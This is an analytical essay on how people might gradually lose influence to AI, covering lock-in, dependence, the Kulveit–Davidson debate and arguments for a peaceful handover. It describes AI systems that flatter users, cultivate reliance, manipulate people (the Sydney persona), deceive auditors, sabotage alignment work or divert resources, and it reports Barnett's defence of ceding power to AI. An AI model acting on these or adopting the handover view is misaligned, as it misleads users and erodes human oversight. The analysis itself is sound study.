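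The researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same pattern before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than estimated 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

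Random assignment shows that the chatbot changed people's word choice, at least for a few minutes. But people pick up words from one another in much the same way, and using a word like "mug" is harmless. The experiment does not show that people absorb values from AI as easily as vocabulary.

In the podcasts, the use of "delve" declined after about the middle of 2024 and eventually fell below its expected level. By then journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common. People seem able to reject a habit that came from machines, but only once they recognise it.

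### The Sydney persona

The best-known example of a machine-made cultural variant is a character called Sydney. In early 2023, some users of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot found that it began to call itself Sydney in long conversations. It became emotional and defensive, and sometimes hostile or manipulative. Users posted the conversations online, and newspapers reported on them.

Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney entered the training data of later models in this way. They point out that Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, needs only a few lines of prompting to behave like Sydney. They see Sydney as an early example of a cultural variant that persists partly because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

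Posts and articles about Sydney very probably reached later training data, but Kulveit and colleagues don't measure their effect. The original Sydney appeared before anyone had written about it, so a model can evidently produce such a character from older material, perhaps including fiction about jealous computers. To separate the influence of the Sydney stories from that of older material, researchers would have to train similar models with and without the stories.

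People also did most of the early spreading because they found the character fascinating, so Sydney is a poor example of machines spreading something that people dislike. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to stop the character from appearing, which shows that people can still deliberately select against a variant when a few firms control the machines that carry it.

### Whether people would still choose

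In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people could keep culture good for them just by choosing what to consume. AI systems may produce nearly everything, but if people have most of the money, producers will have to please them. Some people will fall for addictive or manipulative material, as some already do on TikTok, but they will visibly do badly and lose status. Others will copy the people who do well by choosing things that help them flourish.

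Davidson accepts that the old limit on harm would be gone, so a movement in favour of human extinction would no longer fail just because it had killed off its own workers. But Davidson argues that it would still have trouble finding an audience, because people have strong instincts against dying.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so anyone who produces most of the culture can change what consumers want. Kulveit added that people can have influence without money, and gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any economic power, that influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences. The person replying on Kulveit's behalf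 pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. The owners might be shareholders in a company that competes to make the most clickable posts, regardless of how those posts affect readers.

Another commenter compared AI writers to Voltaire, whom French aristocrats read even though he mocked them, because no writer on their own side was as witty. If AI systems wrote all the most entertaining material, people might likewise absorb arguments for giving AI more power. But AI would also make wit plentiful, so even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the side they preferred. This is a good reply to the fear that machine-made content would overwhelm people, provided they can find the 1% through the systems that recommend content to them.

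Copying people who flourish works best when harm is easy to see and comes quickly. It can also work when harm is slow to appear, as with smoking, but it can take decades. More than 40% of American adults smoked in 1965, many years after doctors had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and fewer than 12% did by 2022. An AI-made habit whose harm took decades to appear could spread through a whole generation first. Faster cultural change would also give people less time to trace the harm to its cause.

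People would also need honest information about who was flourishing. Davidson describes a scenario in which customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop selling blunter ones, and people come to treat warnings as attacks on their own side. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected but still thinks change on that scale is unlikely, partly because employees and customers would have strong reasons to want truthful AI.

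### Memetic capture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further than Kulveit and argues that people might be unable to tell that anything had gone wrong. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but people whose values have gradually changed may feel only that they now want different things. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" for a process in which AI systems take over making, choosing and discussing culture until it no longer mainly serves people, without people being able to recognise the change.

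The paper contains no data of its own and doesn't test its claims that culture is the most dangerous of the three systems and the point where disempowerment begins. It also states as established fact that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a 2014 book chapter that predates most of the period in question. Sahoo describes the formal results as "not empirical claims", and some are true almost by definition, such as the proof that a new kind of AI application can do no cultural harm during a review that bars anyone from releasing it.

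The idea that people can't notice the change is hard to test, because a supporter could count a lack of complaints as evidence for it. The evidence on vocabulary is mixed. Hardly anyone in the picture game noticed the chatbot's influence, but the public did notice "delve", and speakers then used it less.

Sahoo's most useful suggestion is an index of human influence over culture. It would combine the share of people's attention that goes to human-made work, the share of distribution decisions that people make, the share of social time that people spend with one another, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture. Someone who spent three hours a day talking to friends and one hour talking to an AI companion would score 0.75 on social time. The index could reveal a change that people hadn't noticed, because it measures what they do rather than how they feel about it.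 But Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to decide how much each part should count, and by Sahoo's own argument, AI may already have changed what the assemblies' members value.

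## How dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse

Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible", so they need to explain why people who noticed they were losing influence would fail if they tried to take it back.

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on what happened early on, including accidents. Lock-in means that leaving an arrangement is so expensive or disruptive that it persists even when most people would prefer another. Irreversibility is stronger, because no sacrifice people are able to make would let them leave.

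The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence in 1985. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur modelled the general process, in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Economists call this increasing returns.

A simple version of Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them prefer A by five points, and the other half prefer B by five points. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if A happens to get six buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never catches up. This can happen even if B would have become the better technology had it gained as many users.

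Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any keyboard was better than QWERTY. They also argued that when an alternative is much better, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch. This kind of lock-in therefore lasts only while switching costs more than it is worth.

Lock-in would be enough for people to lose influence for decades. An existential catastrophe is permanent, so the loss would have to be irreversible. It would usually become irreversible because the difficulty of going back grew faster than people's ability to overcome it.

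### Lost skills and staff

If employers stop training people for jobs they expect AI to do, fewer people will be able to take those jobs back. Suppose a government agency has 100 experts, loses 10% of those remaining each year, and doesn't replace them. Half are gone in under seven years. If the agency then decides to rebuild, each expert can train only one newcomer at a time, the training takes five years, and experts keep leaving at the same rate.

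| Years of rebuilding | Experts, if rebuilding starts after 7 years | Experts, if rebuilding starts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 |
| 5 | 76 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 (full strength) | 31 |
| 15 | 100 | 49 |
| 20 | 100 | 78 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 (full strength) |

Waiting 13 more years adds about 15 years to the recovery, because experts are also the teachers. AI tutors might make recovery much faster, but an agency would then be relying on AI to train the people it wanted to check its AI systems.

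The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. The government needed more around 2000, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, but it worked, which shows that a government can recover lost skills if it is determined enough.

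*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments often fail to maintain their human expertise. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, and the best forecasters leave because they are always being interrupted. Once expertise falls below some level, rebuilding it has to compete for money with both the next emergency and AI systems that already do the work. Sahoo calls this a "capacity cascade" and puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. The mechanism is plausible, but the figures come from Sahoo's simulation, not from data on any real institution, so they are not worth much as forecasts.

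### Switching costs

An organisation that has built its records, procedures and contracts around one AI system has to pay to leave it. If moving costs £4 million and a rival system would save £500,000 a year, the savings take eight years to cover the cost of moving, and the current supplier can raise its price somewhat without losing the customer. In Paul Klemperer's models of such markets, suppliers charge little at first to win customers and later charge more to those who would find it costly to leave.

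Switching to another AI supplier would not give people more influence. For that, the organisation would have to return decisions to people, which involves different costs. AI that writes software well should make it cheaper to move data between suppliers, but it would not help rebuild a claims department that closed ten years ago.

### An adviser whose influence grows with use

Dependence can also grow when an AI system can only give advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

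Oberman uses ε (epsilon) for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser tries to earn the user's approval. In each round, its two main options are to give the most helpful answer or to "cultivate" reliance with a message that is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. Cultivating reliance lowers approval now but raises it later because, by assumption, people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly.

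In Oberman's main numerical example, cultivating once lowers approval by 0.1 points in that round and raises it by 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, and its influence returns to zero when the session ends. In a session of 15 rounds, cultivating in the first round adds about 0.097 points over the other 14, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, it adds about 0.102. The extra round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy from never cultivating to cultivating.

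If the session never ended and reliance never faded, the same adviser would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and then stop. By then, about 47% of the person's behaviour would follow its advice. A more patient adviser would go further. So the product's design, particularly how long the system remembers a user, can matter as much as the system's aims.

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser recommends. By this measure, she loses power even if the adviser is kind and her life goes well, because she couldn't resist if the adviser stopped being kind. This is close to relative disempowerment, but for one person.

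In the model, checking the AI adviser once before release gives no protection, because reliance can keep growing even when each message is harmless. A fixed cap on ε limits how much control a person can lose, but may still leave the adviser with a reason to cultivate reliance. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes that reason. Neither measure undoes the effects of past advice or restores faded skills, though the model doesn't include skill loss.

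This is a proof about an idealised adviser, not evidence about how chatbots behave, although Oberman cites a study of real chatbot conversations that found measurable deference. The person in the model can only obey or ignore the advice, while a real driver might take the suggested turn as a sign of traffic ahead and choose a third route, or become suspicious of flattery. The exact switch at 16 rounds depends entirely on the chosen numbers, but the basic incentive requires only that reliance raises approval and that the relationship lasts long enough.

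### Competitors who delegate more

A firm that returns decisions to people may fall behind rivals that keep using AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can work around the clock, and that a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while human expertise takes years to develop. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for human workers, but few such costs apply to AI.

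Suppose ten competing firms have dropped human review of their AI systems' decisions because it adds 5% to costs. All ten might prefer that everyone bring it back, but any firm that did so alone would lose customers. A law requiring review at all ten would solve this, so the firms are locked in only as long as the government can't or won't act. The pressure to skip review is also weaker where mistakes are expensive. If unreviewed decisions led to lawsuits that cost more than review, firms that brought it back would have lower costs than their competitors.

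### How much US growth depends on AI

Governments may hesitate to act if their economies depend on AI companies. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The government raised its first estimate of 3.4% partly because companies had invested more in AI and software than it first thought. Even in that first estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Housing investment fell by 3.3%.

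These figures make the economy look more dependent on the build-out than it directly is. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips took away. Analysts cited in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. Very roughly, the build-out added 1.5 points before subtracting imports and close to nothing after subtracting them. This leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which happens in the United States.

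The indirect dependence may be larger. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that AI accounts for almost all investment growth and that people are spending more because their shares have risen, which would leave the economy exposed if an AI bubble burst. Baker also thinks AI is taking construction workers and computer chips away from other projects, so some investment in those projects might return if the boom ended. An economist at the bank BNP Paribas, quoted in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), says AI supports the economy but is "not the only thing driving economic growth".

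When an economy depends on building data centres, politicians have a reason not to upset AI companies before an election. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because an economy can depend on that construction without depending on the work AI does. Railway and internet booms ended in crashes, and governments survived them. Dependence would be much harder to end if hospitals, banks and tax offices could no longer run without AI.

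### What AI companies spent on politics

AI companies can also make reversal harder by spending money on politics. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such spending. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

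Lobbying has grown as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

The companies disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while its rival, Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) finds that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Public First supported Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future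 opposed him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

The spending achieved little in the general election. Only 5% of the spending that Sledge analysed, up to late October, went to closely contested general-election races, apparently because AI had become so unpopular. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. On election night, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

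This is good evidence that companies had not captured American politics by November 2026, and it fits Jedlička's view that people resist. It is weaker evidence about lobbying, which voters rarely see. The companies also had to win over people who still had jobs, paid taxes and could refuse to host a data centre.

### Rivalry between states

Even a government that voters control may fear falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states which rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation could lose ground to states that hand more of this work to AI. There is no world government that could make all states stop handing over work at once.

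A country that went back from AI to human soldiers or officials might manage well until a rival that still relied on AI threatened it. Japan's history with guns is a suggestive precedent. Its armies used guns on a large scale in the late 16th century, but after the civil wars ended its rulers restricted them, and gunmaking declined for some 200 years. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns, but the restraint lasted while the country was at peace and fairly isolated, and Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

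### Why institutions may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people could rely on other institutions to correct one that stops serving them, for example by voting to regulate companies or using public opinion to restrain governments.

Institutions can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. Popular prejudice has produced discriminatory laws, and governments have used their control of information to justify seizing property. AI systems might find opportunities for such harm faster than people do. But institutions can also correct one another. Public health campaigns, lawsuits and taxes helped to cut smoking sharply despite the tobacco companies' influence.

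Dependence is also hard to reverse because a remedy can shift the burden from one institution to another. Redistribution is the main example. Suppose a worker earns 40, pays 12 in tax and receives public services worth 10. The government would lose 12 if she stopped paying, and she would lose 10 but keep her wages if it cut her off. Then AI takes her job, and the government supports her with 30 while she pays 1 in tax. Now the government would lose only 1 if she refused to pay, but she would lose everything she lives on if it withdrew its support.

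Kulveit and colleagues think other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they see and believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the government guards against that, but makes the government more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

In the redistribution example, the government would have more power over the worker, though it might not abuse it. Without redistribution she would be poor straight away, so shifting the burden may still be worthwhile if elections and courts are working well. The strength of those institutions would matter more after the shift than before.

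Dependence may also be hard to reverse because the same incentives affect every institution at the same time. Companies profit from resisting regulation, governments want AI to keep up with other governments, and some people with AI partners want less stigma around such relationships. If the economy, the state and culture each had a hypothetical 20% chance of failing people, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be less than 1%. If one cause drove all three failures, that chance could be as high as 20%. Linked failures therefore make it less likely that at least one institution will stay healthy enough to repair the others. How closely the failures would be linked is still unknown.

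### Dependencies that societies reversed

People have often left arrangements that looked permanent. Sweden drove on the left until September 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right in one morning, although 83% of voters had opposed the change in a 1955 referendum. A state can move everyone off a standard together, which the buyers in Arthur's model can't do because they act one at a time.

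States have also managed this across borders. Refrigerators, aerosols and air conditioners relied on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out almost all production of these chemicals. The treaty limited trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made it harder for firms to gain by moving production abroad. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes and sell them at a profit, which helped.

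Countries sometimes end a dependence at great expense. Germany got about 55% of its gas imports from Russia in 2021, and pipeline deliveries had stopped by September 2022. The cutoff was largely Russia's decision, and German households and factories faced very high prices, but other suppliers were available. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, even though slave owners had many allies in Parliament. It paid the owners £20 million, around 40% of the government's annual spending. A large revolt in Jamaica had helped to convince politicians that keeping slavery would also be costly. People might lose the ability to apply that kind of pressure if AI could replace both workers and soldiers.

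These cases are strong evidence against any claim that dependence on AI is already irreversible. They are weaker evidence about a later stage, because in each case people could still run the alternative and governments still needed people.

The closest parallel may be probation in England and Wales. The government handed the supervision of most offenders to private companies in 2014, was unhappy with the results, and took the work back in 2021. It could because more than 7,000 of the companies' staff moved into the public service and went on supervising offenders. If AI systems had been doing that work for 20 years, the government could still have ended the contracts, but it would have had no staff to take over the work.

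## Whether people can lose power to AI systems that obey them

A government that replaced its probation officers with AI systems could still give those systems orders. If the systems obeyed, losing the staff might not matter much. Many critics of the gradual disempowerment argument make a version of this point, and much of the dispute depends on how closely they assume AI will follow human wishes.

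### What "aligned" can mean

An "aligned" AI system is one that does what people want, but people can use the word for very different systems. The example in the table is a pension fund whose trustees let an AI system manage the money.

| Kind of AI | What it does at the pension fund | Likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Lies to the trustees and moves the money out of their reach | AI takeover |
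| Mildly off target | Learns what pleases the auditors, and neglects whatever they don't check | Gradual disempowerment |
| Obedient to its user | Does what the trustees ask, even at the expense of future pensioners or other funds | Disputed |
| Acting for humanity's considered interests | Looks for what everyone affected would want if they were well informed and had thought it over | Little danger of this kind |

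In the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit called a system aligned if it "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit thinks people could lose power to systems that meet this fairly modest standard, but agrees that if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want on reflection, people would lose power only to AI that wasn't aligned. Much of the disagreement between Kulveit and Davidson is about what "aligned" means, but Davidson also replied that even AI that met the modest standard would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

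Another commenter pointed out that badly aligned AI would be less dangerous if the economy still needed people. Even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, partly because they need them. If human labour lost its value, people would lose this protection, and the same fault in an AI system could do far more damage.

### Davidson's dilemma

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment fall into two groups. In one, AI doesn't really do what people want, so the underlying problem is misaligned AI. In the other, AI does what its operators want, and the problem is power concentration, because most people lose their influence while the owners and officials who give the orders keep theirs.

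As a test, Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them in time. Governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help this small group reach a deal. At worst, a leader could stay in a bunker while AI delegates fought, and then control whatever their own delegates had won.

Some critics think the people in charge wouldn't need a deal to stay in power. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their power, so they would vote against any arrangement that would take it away. An obedient AI system could compete as hard as any other while its owner still decided how to use the gains. On this view, selfishness is enough to keep some people in power, but it doesn't help everyone else.

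Davidson guessed in 2025 that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than the alternatives. If extreme power concentration had a 20% chance, for example, this outcome would have about a 2% chance. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a danger doesn't have to be as likely as a coup to deserve attention, and Davidson qualified the summary of the notes in response. The objection seems right, since few people would ignore a 2% chance of a permanent loss.

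### Whom the AI obeys

In reply, Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people would control states and large companies. Kulveit argues that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution, and expects institutions' AI to serve the institution itself. If the US government's AI served the government as a whole, presidents and officials might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If it obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that change.

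Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's reply doesn't answer either question. One possible answer is that institutions pursue narrower targets than their formal purposes suggest. A benefits agency may exist to relieve poverty but judge its managers by how many cases they close each month. AI that served the agency might close cases very efficiently, and an official who wanted to change the target would have to persuade the treasury, the minister and perhaps a court.

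### Conflicts between obedient systems

AI that obeys its user doesn't settle conflicts between users. Suppose two rival presidents must each decide whether their armed forces' AI needs human approval before it acts. The table scores each outcome for one president, and higher scores are better.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps human approval | 3 | 1 |
| She drops it | 4 | 2 |

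A truthful adviser would tell each president that she does better by dropping human approval, whatever her rival does. If both followed this advice, each would end up with 2, when each could have had 3 if both had kept human approval.

Davidson expects the leaders to escape this trap because they would face the same choice many times. If both have kept human approval so far, a president who drops it gains one point this year but loses one in every later year, once her rival has dropped it too. She therefore does better to keep it as long as she cares at least half as much about each year as about the year before. But this works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and if neither can gain a decisive military advantage by moving first, since its rival would then have no later round in which to punish it.

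Even leaders who want a deal may fail to agree on its terms. The co-author who questioned Davidson's standard of likelihood also noted that there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. If a treaty saved two countries a trillion dollars a year, each might hold out for more than half of the savings.

### What restraint costs

Competition may also put people who insist on staying in charge at a disadvantage. Suppose two teams of people and AI systems are competing. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but requires that its people remain in control. If this requirement makes the second team any less effective at gaining power, the first team should win, though its own people may no longer be running it.

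Much then depends on whether making AI safe sets people back once or continually. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the careful one shrinks by 10% while it makes sure that its AI is safe. If it then grows as fast as its rival, it will keep about 47% of their combined size. If instead the checks slow it down every year, so that it grows by 10% a year while its rival grows by 15%, its share falls from half to 29% after 20 years and about 10% after 50. Critics of the argument tend to expect something like the one-off setback, while its supporters tend to expect something like the continuing one. Nobody knows which is right for systems much more capable than today's.

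Davidson's dilemma would also be weaker if the methods for building well-aligned AI kept making products slower or more expensive. Firms might then not use those methods, even if researchers knew how to make them work. Davidson would count the resulting AI as misaligned, so the dilemma would still hold by definition. But in practice the remedy would be a rule binding every firm, because further alignment research alone wouldn't make firms use the methods.

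People may also give up control knowingly. The same co-author imagines leaders who think, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and let their AI act freely after that. Once some people do this, others may have to do the same to keep up, even if they care about the distant future. Davidson replied that they could hand control to AI that represented their interests. But some leaders might still prefer AI that could act freely if it gained power faster.

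### Advisers whom nobody heeds

Truthful advisers help only people who listen to them. Another reply to Davidson asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers when good ones are available. Davidson thought this problem might matter more for relative than for absolute disempowerment. A president will probably act if her adviser predicts that she will die within five years, but she may not if the adviser predicts that her country will be rich and peaceful for centuries while its people decide very little.

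### The strongest case, according to a critic

Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for the other side. The first attempt assumes that AI doesn't seek power but remains mildly misaligned. In this scenario, about 20 companies across several rival blocs of countries develop the most advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The most competitive systems divert over 99% of what they produce to worthless purposes of their own.

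People might still choose off-target AI systems if those systems earn them more than careful ones. Suppose a careful system earns its owner 1 unit of wealth, while an off-target one produces 300, spends 298 on its own projects and gives its owner 2. The second owner is twice as rich as the first, so other people copy her, and humanity's share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing.

In Davidson's story, people then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI deserves to inherit the world, and others decide that nothing more than 20 years away matters. Hundreds of company leaders, owners and officials would have to agree to stop, but they won't die if they carry on, so they have no urgent selfish reason to stop. Countries also can't easily check one another's AI. A country would have to inspect the code and training data of a rival's system to trust it, but the rival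 refuses because the inspectors might steal its secrets.

Davidson finds this coherent but doubts that culture would change so much, partly because radical changes often happen as older generations die, and Davidson expects people in this future to live much longer. A commenter replied that most old people lose their influence well before they die, because they stop working and lose touch with the people who shape culture.

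AI might not stay slightly misaligned for long. Davidson expects that if millions of AI systems worked on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, fairly well-aligned systems would help to build better ones, while badly aligned systems would sabotage the work or make little progress. The main exception is AI that cares only about earning good marks and doesn't hide its faults. People would probably notice the faults but might not be able to fix them. Davidson's argument is reasonable, though it assumes that somebody keeps paying for the research and uses the results.

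The second attempt is the scenario of flattering AI described earlier, in which researchers have solved alignment but companies stop selling truthful systems. This version is awkward for Davidson's own test because a company's leaders might not admit, even to themselves, that their AI had stopped telling the truth, so the chief executive would have no honest adviser either. A few people who valued the truth could protect their own wealth, but with less than 1% of total wealth, they would lose any vote on what society should do. Davidson still doubts this scenario because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to everything else.

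### Whether people would notice

Davidson thinks people have a good reason to work on other dangers before gradual disempowerment, because it would happen slowly. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop, but people could watch a gradual loss of influence happen, learn from it and use AI to help them respond. If everyone were about to lose everything, everyone would have an enormous incentive to act.

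This assumes that people would notice the loss. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), worries that people may get no clear, dramatic signal that they are losing the ability to shape their future. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Ball argues in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that governments will probably make much of their AI policy amid overlapping emergencies, which makes it hard to think about where society is heading.

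Noticing a problem isn't enough to keep control of an AI system. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time". McKee counts someone as in control only if they can spot serious problems, object to the decision, stop the system and undo its effects, and would face consequences for failing to do so. A hospital director might see that an AI system was wrongly refusing patients and order it to stop, but she couldn't reverse the decisions if nobody at the hospital could assess patients without it.

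### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and organised opposition. This objection rests partly on the idea that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for lost jobs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.

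Opposition could therefore start well before machines replaced most workers. Jedlička calls this kind of sudden upheaval a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. A prediction that AI will disempower everyone might then prove false because people believed it and acted to prevent that outcome.

Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who were English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who were farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither group stopped industrialisation. But Jedlička also mentions American screenwriters, who won limits on the use of AI through a long strike in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than farm labourers did.

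Outcomes may also differ between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union's social protections to soften the shock of lost jobs, and China's government to keep tight control over how companies use AI. This is a fair objection to forecasts that every country will decline in the same way, although a country that limited its use of AI could still come under pressure from one that didn't.

Conflict wouldn't always slow AI down. Jedlička expects some people to form strong attachments to AI companions, and others to depend on AI companies for their living. These "AI-loyalists" might fight as hard against restrictions on AI as other people fight for them. A failed revolt could also strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

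History best supports Jedlička's argument for the period when institutions still need people. The screenwriters had a strong position because the studios needed scripts. The Luddites could break machines, but the government had thousands of soldiers to send against them, and the mills could find other workers. If AI did the work and the policing, a later movement might be in a weaker position than the Luddites were. Opposition therefore has a much better chance if it comes early, before the loss of power is locked in. Jedlička's argument that people react in advance is the best reason to think it would come in time.

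### Whether handing over decisions is bad

Both sides have mostly treated the loss of human influence as something to avoid. Davidson questions this when AI is well aligned and more competent than people, and compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. On this view, the test is whether the decisions are good for people and are what they would have wanted. The comparison leaves out that a ten-year-old will grow up and take over her own affairs, whereas people who had handed everything to AI might never get that chance.

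Matthew Barnett goes further and defends a peaceful decline in human power even if AI systems have their own goals. In a January 2025 online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compared humanity to the aristocracy, whose decline left many aristocrats comfortable and most other people better off. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. Barnett thinks people should let AI systems that act peacefully and lawfully pursue their own aims, as parents let their children do when they grow up.

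Ian Turner asked what people could offer in trade if machines were better at nearly everything. Barnett answered that people would have land, businesses and investments, and that the law would protect them. He argued that any one person is already helpless against everyone else combined, yet most people don't live in fear of the rest of society. Turner replied that chimpanzees couldn't have made a law to keep humans out of their forests, and that superintelligent AI would probably invest better than people and so end up owning all the capital.

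Barnett is right that weak individuals can live safely among much stronger groups. But the law protects them partly because the judges, police officers and voters who uphold it want the same protection for themselves. AI systems might also want stable laws, but not necessarily laws that protect people. The moral part of the argument depends on whether AI systems can have experiences or interests. If they can't, a shift of power from people to AI wouldn't benefit anyone the way the aristocracy's decline benefited commoners.

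### The dispute among AI companies

The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, they say people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers.

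Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Rival executives opposed a handover more firmly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

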